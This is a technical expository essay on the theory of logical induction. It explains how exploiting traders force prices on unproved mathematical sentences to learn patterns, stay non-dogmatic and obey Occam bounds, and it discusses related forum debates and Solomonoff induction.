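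To see why, suppose the price of the nth theorem on the nth day fell below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait until it was worth a dollar in every plausible world, and then buy again the next time the price fell below 95 cents. Each round earns at least 5 cents. The waits may keep getting longer, but the criterion doesn't penalize waiting, so the winnings still grow without limit.

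The trader holds only one unproved share at a time to limit its possible losses. If it bought every day, it might collect unproved shares much faster than the deductive process settled them. All of those shares would be worthless in the worst plausible world, so its possible losses would be unbounded. The trader also has to know when a share has settled, and checking this can be slow. It runs the check for a limited number of steps each day and treats the share as unsettled until the check finishes, which delays its profits but doesn't prevent them.

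Garrabrant and colleagues draw an analogy to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one long before he could prove it.

Matching the nth sentence to the nth day is an arbitrary choice. The even-numbered sentences on an efficient list form an efficient list, as do the odd-numbered ones, so the theorem also requires learning the original list at two sentences a day. The essential restriction is that some program can produce the list in polynomial time. The theorem gives no date by which the learning must happen.

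### Relations between unknown answers

We can know that a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which. If the output is hard to predict, there may be no efficient way for a trader to pick which of the three claims to buy. But the sum of their prices is still constrained. When an efficient program lists groups of k sentences, and the theory proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true, the prices of the nth group on day n must add up to 1 in the limit.

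Suppose shares in the claims about the three possible outputs on some input cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Before the deductive process has worked out how the claims are related, all three are true in some plausible world, so the trader could be down as much as $1.80. Eventually exactly one is true in every plausible world. The trader then owes $1 and is 20 cents ahead, whatever the output. If the prices add up to less than $1, it buys all three instead. By trading one group at a time, it could repeat this forever if the sum of the prices kept differing from $1 by some fixed amount.

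Each completed round is a small Dutch book, and the trader makes it without any opinion about what the program will do. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one reason their framework succeeds. Many methods that combine expert advice require every expert to predict the world, whereas a trader needs to spot only one kind of mistake in the combined prices. It might know only that a sentence and its double negation should have the same price.

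This requirement goes beyond coherence of the limiting credences. A reasoner could price both "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" at a dollar until the program finished, then correct itself, and its limiting credences could still be coherent. But if it did the same for input after input, a trader could profit from the contradiction every time.

The same argument covers any linear relation between truth values that an efficient program can write down, as long as the numbers in the relation stay within a fixed bound. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, their prices must approach a total of 3, even when nobody can tell which three. If an error in one program always means that a second program outputs 0, the price of the second program outputting 0 must end up at least as high as the price of the error.

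### Prices that are wrong on average

Many sentences follow no simple rule, so we can ask only whether their prices are right on average. The most familiar test is calibration, which requires that about 80 percent of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors, but point out that a reasoner can cheat by pricing some sentences it knows to be true at 80 cents, to make up for others at that price that turn out true too rarely.

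A stronger test looks for bias on any part of the sequence that an efficient method can pick out. Give the sentence for day i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights may depend continuously on the prices, and they must add up to infinity so that the test never runs out of cases. One weighting might select the even days, and another the days when the price is above 50 cents. If every sentence is eventually proved or refuted, the bias after n days is

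Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − truth value of φᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from day 1 to day n and the truth value is 1 or 0. Positive bias means that the prices were too high on average.

For every such weighting, a logical inductor's bias must come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this recurring unbiasedness.

The trader behind the theorem makes long runs of small purchases. Suppose the bias stayed below −2ε from some day on, so that prices were too low by at least 2ε on average. A run that starts on day k buys at most ε/(k + 1) of a share each day, in proportion to the weights, until it has bought one share in total. The purchases have to be small because the bias is an average from day 1 and the trader missed the early days. At this size, the missed days and the last partial purchase can cost it at most ε, so the run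 has earned at least ε once everything has settled. A trader that repeats such runs, and limits how much it has open at once, can make unlimited profits.

The argument works only if the bias stays on one side of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a sequence they call "clusters", which comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Every sentence in the kth block states that the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4,4) is already far too large to write out.

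Someone who can't predict these digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. By its end, each block holds about 90 percent of all the sentences so far, so at least about 90 percent of them are true at the end of a true block, and at most about 10 percent are true at the end of a false block. A reasoner who always said 50 percent would therefore look far too low at the end of true blocks and far too high at the end of false ones, even though its price was sensible throughout. Its bias would cross 0 each time the share of true sentences swung between these extremes, which is all that recurring unbiasedness requires.

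### When the answers arrive in time

The clusters cause trouble because thousands of bets depend on one digit, and the answer comes long after the block has ended. If the answers arrive between bets, the bias must converge to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unbiasedness from feedback. The weighting may select only days from some list f(1), f(2), f(3), …, spaced so that a program can work out the answer to each day's sentence by the next day on the list, in time proportional to that next day's number.

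The trader starts with a dollar and stakes a fixed small fraction of its current wealth on each selected sentence. It sells its shares on the next selected day. By then a fast program can compute the answer, so a version of provability induction has already brought the price close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the selected sentences cost 50 cents and come true 60 percent of the time. If the trader buys a tenth of a share for each dollar it has, a true sentence multiplies its wealth by about 1.05 and a false one by about 0.95. A hundred bets with 60 successes turn one dollar into about 2.40, and a thousand bets at the same rate turn it into more than 6,000. Gamblers call this the Kelly strategy. Because the trader stakes only a fraction of its wealth each time, it can't lose more than its first dollar.

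Swings in the bias no longer prevent exploitation. Suppose the bias kept returning to some fixed distance below 0, with periods of overpricing in between. The trader might lose much of its wealth during those periods, but its wealth would reach a new high each time the bias returned to that level, because it would have made many more bets by then. Exploitation requires only that the trader's net worth exceed each limit at some time, not that it stay above it.

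### The digits of π

A reasoner's prices can be unbiased on average and still be silly individually. Consider the sentences "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7". Each one is quick to write down, but for large n no one could compute the digit by day n, so the sensible price is about 10 cents. A reasoner that priced half of these sentences at 20 cents and the other half at nothing would still get the average right.

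Garrabrant and colleagues define when a sequence of sentences looks random to a trader. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences converges to p on every weighting that an efficient method can compute from the day and the prices. No efficient method can then find a part of the sequence where the sentences are true more or less often than elsewhere. If every sentence in such a sequence is eventually proved or refuted, the price of the nth sentence on day n must converge to p.

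Suppose the digits are pseudorandom in this sense, with frequency 1/10, but the price repeatedly falls to 6 cents. A trader buys whenever this happens, never holding more than one open share in total. An efficient method determines how much it buys each time, so a tenth of the shares it buys pay out in the long run. It therefore pays 6 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average. It may lose money during a bad run, but its losses are bounded because the proportion of winning shares converges to a tenth. If the price repeatedly rises to 15 cents, the trader sells instead. Provability induction is the special case where the frequency is 1, since every sentence in a list of theorems is true.

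The price of 10 cents therefore depends on the assumption that no efficient method can predict these digits of π even slightly. If one could, a trader could use it, and a logical inductor's prices would have to reflect the method's predictions. The prices match the learned frequency when there is no better pattern to find.

The clusters fail this definition of pseudorandomness because their overall frequency of truth never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem that tests only weightings whose total weight between any day n and some later day f(n) is limited. We can choose f(n) late enough for the answers to have arrived. Such a weighting can include only a few sentences' worth of weight from each block, so the same digit can't be counted thousands of times. If the even and odd digits still look like fair coin tosses under every such test, a logical inductor's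 price for each cluster sentence must converge to 50 cents. These prices are sensible even though the inductor's calibration record looks terrible on most days.

Another theorem, preemptive learning, needs no assumption about how often the sentences are true. Suppose the price of each digit claim was 50 cents when the claim first came up, then fell to 10 cents before the deductive process settled it. A trader could profit by selling at 50 cents and buying back at 10, without ever learning the digit. So if the prices of such claims always end up near a certain level, an unexploitable market must learn to price new claims near that level from the start.

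### A Bayesian who misses the even bits

A trader can specialize. For example, it can bet only on the even-numbered bits of a stream and lose nothing by ignoring the odd ones. But a hypothesis in an ordinary Bayesian mixture has to give a credence to every bit, and its weight in the mixture depends on how well it predicts all of them.

This difference can stop a coherent reasoner from learning a very simple pattern. An example comes from the discussion under cousin_it's post on the online forum LessWrong, *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018). It starts with any prior P and a stream of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 1, and each odd-numbered bit is whichever value P makes less likely. A second prior, H, assigns probability 1 to the correct value of each odd bit but treats the even bits as tosses of a fair coin. A reasoner who puts half its credence on each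 prior has the prior (P + H)/2, which is coherent because an average of two coherent priors is always coherent.

Over each pair of bits, H gives the odd bit a credence of 1 and the even bit a credence of 1/2, so its credence in the data so far is cut exactly in half. P gives the odd bit at most 1/2, so its credence in the data falls by at least as much. H therefore never falls behind P, and just before each even bit, when H has got the odd bit right, it has at least twice P's weight. Even if P is certain that the next bit is a 1, the mixture's credence is at most

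2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

The reasoner's probability for each even bit never rises above 2/3, however long the pattern continues, even if P knew about the even bits from the start. If the deductive process reveals each bit the day after the reasoner prices it, a trader who buys a share in every even bit earns at least 33 cents each time and has at most 67 cents at risk. A logical inductor would therefore have to learn the pattern.

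An even simpler case, also from cousin_it, uses a stream of only 0s. The reasoner starts by splitting its credence equally between "the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random" and "the odd bits are 0 and the even bits are random". The credence in the first hypothesis then moves between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. The data never contradict either hypothesis, and each regains on the bits it predicts to be 0 the credence it loses on the bits it treats as random.

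Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*, replied that this is an objection to Bayesian reasoning only when the prior gives the real world probability 0. That applies here, because the mixture's credence in the stream so far shrinks towards 0 as the stream gets longer.

Garrabrant added that logic is too complicated for any hypothesis in the logical induction algorithm to predict in full, so the algorithm lets hypotheses gain credibility by predicting part of it well. The other side of the exchange was not ready to give up the idea that any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. I don't think the two positions are far apart. The example is not a problem for a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the right one. But no computable hypothesis can get every sentence of arithmetic right, so no computable list includes the right hypothesis for arithmetic.

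A rich enough mixture can still learn partial patterns. The best-known candidate is the universal semimeasure, Solomonoff's weighting of bit strings, which exceeds some fixed fraction of every weighting that a program can approximate from below. The main example in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) is a stream where each even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. The universal semimeasure leaves some weight on the possibility that the stream stops, and without a correction for this it can fail to learn the repetition. If we rescale its credences in 0 and 1 at each step to add up to 1, its credence in the correct even bit converges to 1. Lattimore and colleagues prove the same for every computable pattern of this kind.

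The learning can be slower for a pattern inside an otherwise arbitrary stream than for a fully computable stream. If a program of k bits generates the whole stream, the total error over all time is at most about 0.69k plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that no such fixed bound exists in general for patterns inside an arbitrary stream. For some computable pattern, there are longer and longer strings that fit it and on which the total error grows roughly like the logarithm of the length. The sum of the squared errors is bounded, but the bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern.

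These results concern predicting the next bit once all the earlier ones are known. Vanessa Kosoy, whose criticism led to the retraction of the LessWrong post, pointed out that they don't cover relations between future bits. She knew of no proof that, when two future bits must be equal, Solomonoff's method gives them the same credence before either has appeared. For logical inductors, the theorems about related sentences guarantee something similar.

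In the same discussion, Garrabrant argued that if Solomonoff's method does learn partial patterns, it does so because of its class of hypotheses and not the way it combines them. Adding one uncomputable hypothesis that predicts the odd bits correctly could prevent this learning, as H does in the example. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows how the right class of hypotheses can guarantee the learning. The method turns a partial rule, such as "every even bit repeats the one before", into a complete hypothesis by using the mixture's credences wherever the rule makes no prediction. The completed hypothesis then does exactly as well as the mixture on the odd bits and can do better only on the even ones. If it belongs to the mixture with a starting weight of c, its credence in the data can never be more than 1/c times the mixture's, so the mixture has to learn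 the rule.

The completed hypothesis is circular because it uses the credences of a mixture that already includes it. Kusum handles this circularity with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, where any fixed answer would produce a contradiction. Logical induction handles a similar circularity between prices and trades by requiring trades to vary continuously with prices. But a trader who knows only about the even bits needs no credences for the odd ones, so it doesn't have to take any from the mixture.

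## Why can a bet that never pays out count as exploitation?

Nearly all the traders described so far wait for the deductive process to settle their bets. It never settles a bet on an independent sentence, because the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence. A trader can still exploit bad prices on such sentences, so a reasoner isn't free to price them however it likes, even though nobody will ever have to pay up.

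In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the deductive process reveals "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares together are worth at least 10 dollars. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can repeat this every day and make at least 5 dollars each time. The trader exploits the market even though no proof ever shows which shares have won.

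This trader gains in every plausible world, much as in a Dutch book, but the definition of exploitation requires less. A trader's losses must stay within a fixed limit in all plausible worlds, but its gains only have to be unlimited in some of them. If φ is independent, no proof ever rules out the worlds where φ is true or the worlds where it is false. A trader can therefore exploit the market by gaining without limit in the worlds where φ is true while losing at most a dollar in the worlds where it is false.

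### Long odds on one sentence

Suppose the theory can't refute φ, but the reasoner's price for φ sinks towards 0. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who bets on φ with a single dollar. When the price first falls below 1/2, the trader spends 50 cents, which buys at least one share. When it falls below 1/4, the trader spends 25 cents on at least one more, then 12.5 cents below 1/8, and so on. If it gets exactly one share each time, its position develops like this:

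| Purchases so far | Latest price | Total spent | Net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.94 | −0.94 | +3.06 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +9.00 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +19.00 |

The trader spends at most a dollar in total, but every purchase adds a share, and if the price goes to 0, the purchases never stop. There is always a plausible world where φ is true, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor must therefore have a limiting credence above 0 in every sentence that the theory can't refute. The same argument applied to a sentence's negation shows that the limiting credence in the sentence is below 1 unless the theory proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

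This trader can exploit the market only if the price approaches 0. If the price settles at one in a thousand, a dollar buys a thousand shares and can win at most 999 dollars. A price of one in a trillion allows a larger profit, but still a bounded one. Non-dogmatism therefore rules out certainty about independent sentences but allows any lesser degree of confidence.

It also restricts only where the prices end up. Cromwell's law, applied strictly, would forbid a price of 0 on any day for a sentence that nobody has refuted, but a logical inductor can break that rule. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a sequence of prices is a logical inductor, so we could set every price to 0 on day 23. Any trader's winnings from that day would be finite. The reasoner can return to sensible prices on day 24, whereas a Bayesian whose credence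 reaches 0 can't raise it by conditionalizing.

### Infinitely many axioms at once

A reasoner can give each sentence of a theory a credence above 0 and still give the whole theory a credence of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are infinite in number. Suppose the reasoner's own theory is pure logic, the reasoner knows nothing about the symbol "∈" in its language, and it treats each ZFC axiom about "∈" as an independent toss of a fair coin. It then gives the first n axioms together a credence of 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks toward 0 as n grows, so its credence that all the axioms are true is 0.

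A stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, rules this out. Take any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out, however slowly. If the whole list is consistent with the theory, there is a single number ε above 0 such that

P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n.

Let φₙ be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, there is a fixed ε > 0 such that the reasoner's limiting credence in φₙ is at least ε for every n. The reasoner therefore has a positive limiting credence that all the axioms hold.

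The proof starts with a team of traders. The kth trader buys sentences from the list whenever they cost less than 1/(k + 1), until it holds k + 1 shares, which cost it at most a dollar in total. It keeps rechecking earlier sentences, because a price may take a long time to fall. Since the list is consistent, there is always a plausible world where all its sentences are true. Every share the trader holds is worth a dollar in that world, so once it has all k + 1, it is at least k dollars ahead there. If there were no ε, each trader would eventually find a sentence cheap enough to complete its purchases.

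No strategy on the team wins an unlimited amount alone, but one trader can imitate all of them with different stakes. It risks half a dollar on a strategy that can win 2 dollars for each dollar risked, a quarter on one that can win 8, an eighth on one that can win 24, and so on. At these stakes, the strategies can win 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on, while the combined risk never exceeds a dollar.

Uniform non-dogmatism also excludes some priors that classical coherence permits. Suppose the sentences concern an infinite string of bits that the deductive process never reveals, and φₙ is "the first n bits are all 1s". Under Laplace's rule, the credence in φₙ shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the limiting credences of a logical inductor can't follow that rule.

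### Almost a Dutch book

Philosophers have an older argument against credences of 0. They call an agent's credences regular if every proposition that is true in some possible world has a positive credence. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* sets out an "almost" Dutch book against agents whose credences are not regular. An agent with a credence of 0 in a possible proposition is willing to give away a bet that pays £1 if the proposition is true. The agent then loses £1 in some worlds and gains nothing in any. Refusing to give the bet away is never worse and sometimes better, so decision theorists call giving it away weakly dominated.

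An agent can break the rule without having an explicit credence of 0 in anything. It might have a credence of 1/2 that tomorrow will be rainy, the same credence that tomorrow will be rainy and hot, and no opinion about "rainy but not hot". It will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if tomorrow is rainy, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if tomorrow is rainy and hot. The two bets cancel out unless tomorrow is rainy but not hot, in which case the agent loses £10. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* sketches a proof that a set of bets like this exists against any credences that can't be extended to regular ones.

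The agent in the almost Dutch book takes a risk and gets nothing for it. A reasoner facing the non-dogmatism trader keeps the trader's money if φ is false, so its bets are not weakly dominated. Its mistake is to accept worse and worse odds without limit, eventually risking a dollar to gain a millionth of a dollar. The almost Dutch book requires a price of exactly 0 and works immediately. The non-dogmatism trader can exploit a price that only approaches 0, but it can't exploit a single day at 0.

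Neither argument is likely to persuade an agent that is certain φ is false, because the agent thinks the loss has no chance of happening. To be persuaded, it would have to care about possible worlds to which it gives zero credence.

No reasoner can give every infinite string of bits a positive credence, so regularity is sometimes impossible to satisfy. Non-dogmatism avoids this problem because there are only countably many sentences and countably many programs that could list them. But it doesn't guarantee a positive credence for an infinite string that no program can write out.

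### No fixed set of prices can pass

In the 2018 forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, Diffractor used strings of this kind to prove that a trader can exploit any constant distribution, meaning a reasoner who posts the same price list every day. This is true however good the list is.

The hidden string of bits has 2ᵐ possible beginnings of length m, and exactly one of them is correct. Their prices have to add up to 1, or a trader could exploit the difference. None of the prices can be 0, because the non-dogmatism trader would exploit that. Since the 2ᵐ prices add up to 1, at least one is no more than 1/2ᵐ.

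Diffractor's trader goes through all the beginnings in order of length. Each day it sells whatever it holds and spends one dollar on the next beginning. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it is never more than a dollar down. But the cheaper the beginning, the more shares a dollar buys. If the reasoner prices the bits as tosses of a fair coin, and the hidden string happens to be all 1s, the trader's record looks like this:

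| Day | Beginning held | Price | Shares | Net worth, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1/4 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 11 | 1/4 | 4 | +3 |
| 7 | 000 | 1/8 | 8 | −1 |
| 14 | 111 | 1/8 | 8 | +7 |
| 2,046 | ten 1s | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | +1,023 |

The trader exploits the reasoner because it never risks more than a dollar and its possible gains have no limit. Uniform non-dogmatism already rules out fair-coin prices, since a program can write out a string of 1s. Diffractor argues that every other fixed price list fails too, even one that protects every string a program can write out.

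A single world can supply all the gains. We can build a string from the empty string by repeatedly adding whichever bit gives the longer beginning the lower price. Each added bit cuts the price by at least half, because the prices of the two possible extensions add up to the price of the beginning they extend. In the world where this is the hidden string, the trader's net worth reaches at least $1, then $3, $7, $15 and so on.

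The limit P∞ of a logical inductor is a fixed price list. A reasoner that could somehow post P∞ from the first day would fail the criterion, even though P∞ is coherent. The logical inductor that approaches P∞ passes. Its prices keep moving, so a trader who spends a dollar on shares today can't count on selling them for a dollar tomorrow. The criterion is therefore a condition on the whole history of prices, not on their limit alone.

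Peano arithmetic doesn't come with a hidden string of bits, so Diffractor built one out of independent sentences. The first sentence states that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the second that Peano arithmetic plus the first sentence is consistent, and so on. A commenter on the post points out a mistake in this example. The second sentence implies the first, because any contradiction in the smaller theory would also be in the larger one, so no possible world has a string that begins "false, true". The commenter suggests using self-referential sentences like Gödel's, built so that every pattern of true and false is possible.

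The theorem holds despite the mistake, even without this remedy. In Diffractor's example, all the true sentences have to come before all the false ones, which leaves m + 1 possible beginnings of length m. A bet on the cheapest one costs at most 1/(m + 1), so the trader's possible gains still have no limit. But there are only countably many complete patterns, so a reasoner could give each of them a positive credence. The large gains would then come from different worlds, and the stronger claim about a single world needs the commenter's remedy.

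### Two conditions in one criterion

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* traces the odd result to two separate conditions inside the criterion. One is a no-arbitrage condition, which forbids unlimited gains in every plausible world. The other is an "Occamian" condition, which forbids the reasoner to underprice anything so severely that a trader could make unlimited gains in some plausible world. (The name refers to Ockham's razor, since simpler sentences get a higher minimum price.)

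The theorems about learning from settled sentences need only the no-arbitrage condition. A trader that buys underpriced theorems, or sells three incompatible claims for more than a dollar in total, eventually comes out ahead in every world that is still plausible. Such traders would still count as exploiting the market if the definition required gains in every plausible world. The non-dogmatism trader would no longer count, because it loses its dollar wherever φ is false. So the part of the criterion that looks like a rule about sensible priors depends on the decision to count gains that occur in only some plausible worlds, and a critic can reject that decision and keep the rest of the criterion.

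Diffractor thinks the Occamian condition is too strong and offers two ways to weaken it. Under the first, a trader's unlimited gains count only if they occur in a set of worlds that has positive probability under some appropriate measure. The world where Diffractor's trader beats P∞ has no finite description. If a program could write out its string, uniform non-dogmatism would keep the price of every prefix above some ε, so the prices could not keep halving. It may be unreasonable to require a reasoner to avoid exploitation in worlds that have no finite description.

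The difficulty with this proposal is choosing the measure. If we use the reasoner's own credences, a reasoner who gives φ a credence of 0 will also give probability 0 to every world where a trader might punish that credence, and non-dogmatism will disappear completely. Choosing any other measure looks a lot like choosing a prior.

The second proposal requires the trader's net worth in some world to grow towards infinity and stay high, while the current definition only requires it to keep reaching new peaks. Diffractor's trader would fail the proposed test. In the table it is 3 dollars ahead on day 6, then a dollar behind until day 14, and it spends longer and longer periods in debt as the beginnings get longer.

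The commenter who corrected the example argues that this proposal doesn't rescue constant distributions either. A different trader can hold on to its shares and bet on a growing conjunction of sentences, φ₁, then φ₁ ∧ φ₂, then φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃, choosing each new sentence so that a share of the nth conjunction costs at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar. It spends 1/2ⁿ of a dollar on the nth conjunction and gets at least one share. The trader spends at most a dollar in total, and in a world where all the sentences are true, its net worth grows by at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars with the nth purchase and never falls.

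The trader uses the non-dogmatism strategy again, but moves to a more specific claim each time. For the hidden string, the nth sentence can be a guess about the nth bit. No program could write out this string, but the trader can follow it by comparing the reasoner's prices.

The trader's orders have to vary continuously with those prices, so it can't simply check whether a conjunction costs more than 1/2ⁿ. The commenter instead uses sharper and sharper approximate tests. If the nth conjunction turns out to be too expensive, the trader replaces the nth sentence with another and sells every conjunction that contains the old one. If prices are constant, it gets back exactly what it paid. The commenter presents this as a sketch and expects the remaining details to be routine.

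### A weaker criterion

In later online discussions, one reader cited the result as a reason to give up on logical induction. Someone replying to the same worry called the result puzzling but not serious, because a logical inductor does, in a precise sense, trust its future prices more than its present ones.

The reply also described some unpublished work from memory, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof. The work concerns a weaker criterion that some constant distributions meet. The two criteria differ for a single deductive process. But if the recollection is right, any rule that sets prices from what the deductive process has revealed, and meets the weaker criterion for *every* deductive process, also meets the original criterion for every deductive process, so weakening the criterion would not let in any new general method of reasoning.

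There is no published proof of this, and the person who recalled the theorem warned that it might need further technical assumptions. In another informal account of the result, the two criteria agree whenever the prices are computable, and the weaker one requires traders to actually make the money. That sounds similar to Diffractor's second proposal, and without an exact definition it is hard to tell how this criterion avoids the commenter's objection.

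The distinction between one deductive process and all of them matters even if the recalled theorem needs changes. Suppose the deductive process reveals a stream of bits, and a reasoner's program already contains the rule that generates them. The reasoner's prices for the bits are right from the first day, so no trader can profit from them. But the reasoner hasn't learned anything. If the process revealed a different stream, the reasoner would keep making its old predictions, and a trader could profit whenever they were wrong.

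A rule that has to work for every deductive process can't rely on such foreknowledge, so its prices can't be constant. One process might reveal that the first bit is 1 and another that it is 0, and no fixed price for "the first bit is 1" is right in both cases. If the price is wrong, a trader could buy or sell one share a day and, once the bit was known, gain in every plausible world, so even the weaker criterion should exclude constant prices. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct avoids this problem because it takes any deductive process as input and adjusts its prices to what that process reveals.

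## Does it force a preference for simple hypotheses?

A logical inductor must keep some credence in every sentence that the theory can't refute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove minimums for that credence, called the Occam bounds, which are higher for sentences that a short program can print. But a reasoner can satisfy these bounds and still be almost certain of the more complicated of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

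### Simplicity as program length

A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program. Suppose it reads its program from a tape, one bit at a time. The prefix complexity of a sentence φ, written κ(φ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine output φ.

Long sentences can have low complexity. A short program with a loop can print a million clauses stating that the first hidden bit is 1, the second hidden bit is 1, and so on. But a sentence that lists the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a thousand bits.

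The Occam bounds state that every logical inductor has a constant C above 0 such that, for every sentence φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory can't refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory can't prove φ.

Each extra bit of complexity halves the minimum credence.

### Dividing a dollar among all sentences

The proof uses a team of traders, each with one dollar to spend across all the sentences in the language. Every trader sets aside 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, where κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ. One dollar is enough because 2^(−κ(φ)) is also the chance that a series of fair coin tosses, fed to the machine as input, begins with that program. The machine outputs at most one sentence on any tape, so only one of these events can happen at a time, and their chances add up to at most 1.

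The kth trader buys φ when its price is below 1/(k + 1) of the budget for φ, and stops once it has k + 1 shares. The third trader's limits look like this:

| Complexity of the sentence | Budget, in dollars | Buys below | Maximum shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/128 | 4 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/4,096 | 4 |

Suppose no constant C worked. Then for every k, the price of some sentence that the theory can't refute would settle low enough for the kth trader to buy all k + 1 shares, and that trader would be at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world. One trader could then imitate the whole team at shrinking stakes and exploit the market, as in the proof of uniform non-dogmatism.

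No program can compute κ(φ) for every sentence, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually print φ. The traders therefore start with low estimates of the budgets and raise them as they find shorter programs. They never overspend, because the estimates approach the true budgets from below.

The upper bound follows from applying the lower bound to the negation of φ, which takes only a few more bits to print than φ. A simple sentence and its negation are therefore about equally simple, and they can't both be probable, so the bounds are limited as a guide to which sentences to believe.

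### How little the bounds rank

Suppose C is 2⁻²⁰, and consider two incompatible hypotheses, with complexities 10 and 40, that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Their minimum credences are 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) and 2⁻⁶⁰ (about one in a billion billion). The Occam bounds therefore permit a credence of 0.01 in the simpler hypothesis and 0.99 in the more complex one. Some logical inductors have limiting credences like these.

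The two hypotheses even have the same maximum credence, 1 − 2⁻³⁰. For the simple one, this is the theorem's upper bound. The complex one can't go higher because the simple one must have a credence of at least 2⁻³⁰. For any finite list of independent sentences, every assignment of credences strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the bounds if C is small enough.

Large families of hypotheses are different. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities for the first thousand bits of a hidden string. Suppose the sentence that all thousand bits are 1 has complexity 30. With the same C, its credence must be at least 2⁻⁵⁰. At most 2⁵⁰ of the possibilities can have a credence that high, because credences in mutually exclusive sentences add up to at most 1. The string of 1s must therefore rank above all but a tiny fraction of the others. But the few that rank above it could be any strings, including ones with no pattern.

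### Changing the machine

Complexity also depends on which universal machine we use to measure it. Call the machine in the last example U, and the two hypotheses A and B. We can build another universal machine, V, that outputs B if the first bit on its tape is 1. If the first bit is 0, V runs U on the rest of the tape. On V, B has a complexity of one bit, and every other sentence has a complexity one bit higher than on U.

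| | Complexity on U | Minimum credence, C = 2⁻²⁰ | Complexity on V | Minimum credence, C = 2⁻⁵⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 10 | 2⁻³⁰ | 11 | 2⁻⁷⁰ |
| Hypothesis B | 40 | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 1 | 2⁻⁶⁰ |

Any credences that satisfy the bounds for U with the first constant also satisfy them for V with the second. For the same reasoner, then, whether A or B has the higher minimum depends on the machine.

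Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their theorems hold for every universal machine, since changing the machine changes only the constant. For the same reason, we can't use the theorems to determine which of two particular sentences is simpler. The constant also differs between logical inductors, and the theorem sets no lower limit that applies to all of them.

Two attempts to avoid the problem by finding the most natural machine did not succeed. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reports that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a version of Solomonoff's theory that doesn't depend on the machine, but concluded that the dependence can't be removed completely. Solomonoff also looked for an objective choice for a long time, but came to regard the machine as a subjective part of a reasoner's prior information.

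### Predicting a hidden string

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result about infinite strings of bits that the deductive process never reveals. The result compares P∞ with the universal semimeasure M. We can define M by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine that prints bits as it runs. M(σ) is the chance that its output begins with the string σ. Strings with short programs get more weight because coin tosses are more likely to produce those programs.

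Let P∞(σ) be the limiting credence that the hidden string begins with σ. P∞ dominates M, which means that there is a constant C above 0 such that

P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every finite string σ.

Domination is much stronger than the Occam bounds for patterns that go on forever. Suppose that for each n, a trader has a budget for betting on the claim that the first n bits are all 1s. These budgets add up to at most a dollar, so the minimum probabilities from the Occam bounds must shrink to 0 as n grows. But if a 40-bit program prints 1s forever, M gives every claim a probability of at least 2⁻⁴⁰, and domination keeps P∞ above C × 2⁻⁴⁰.

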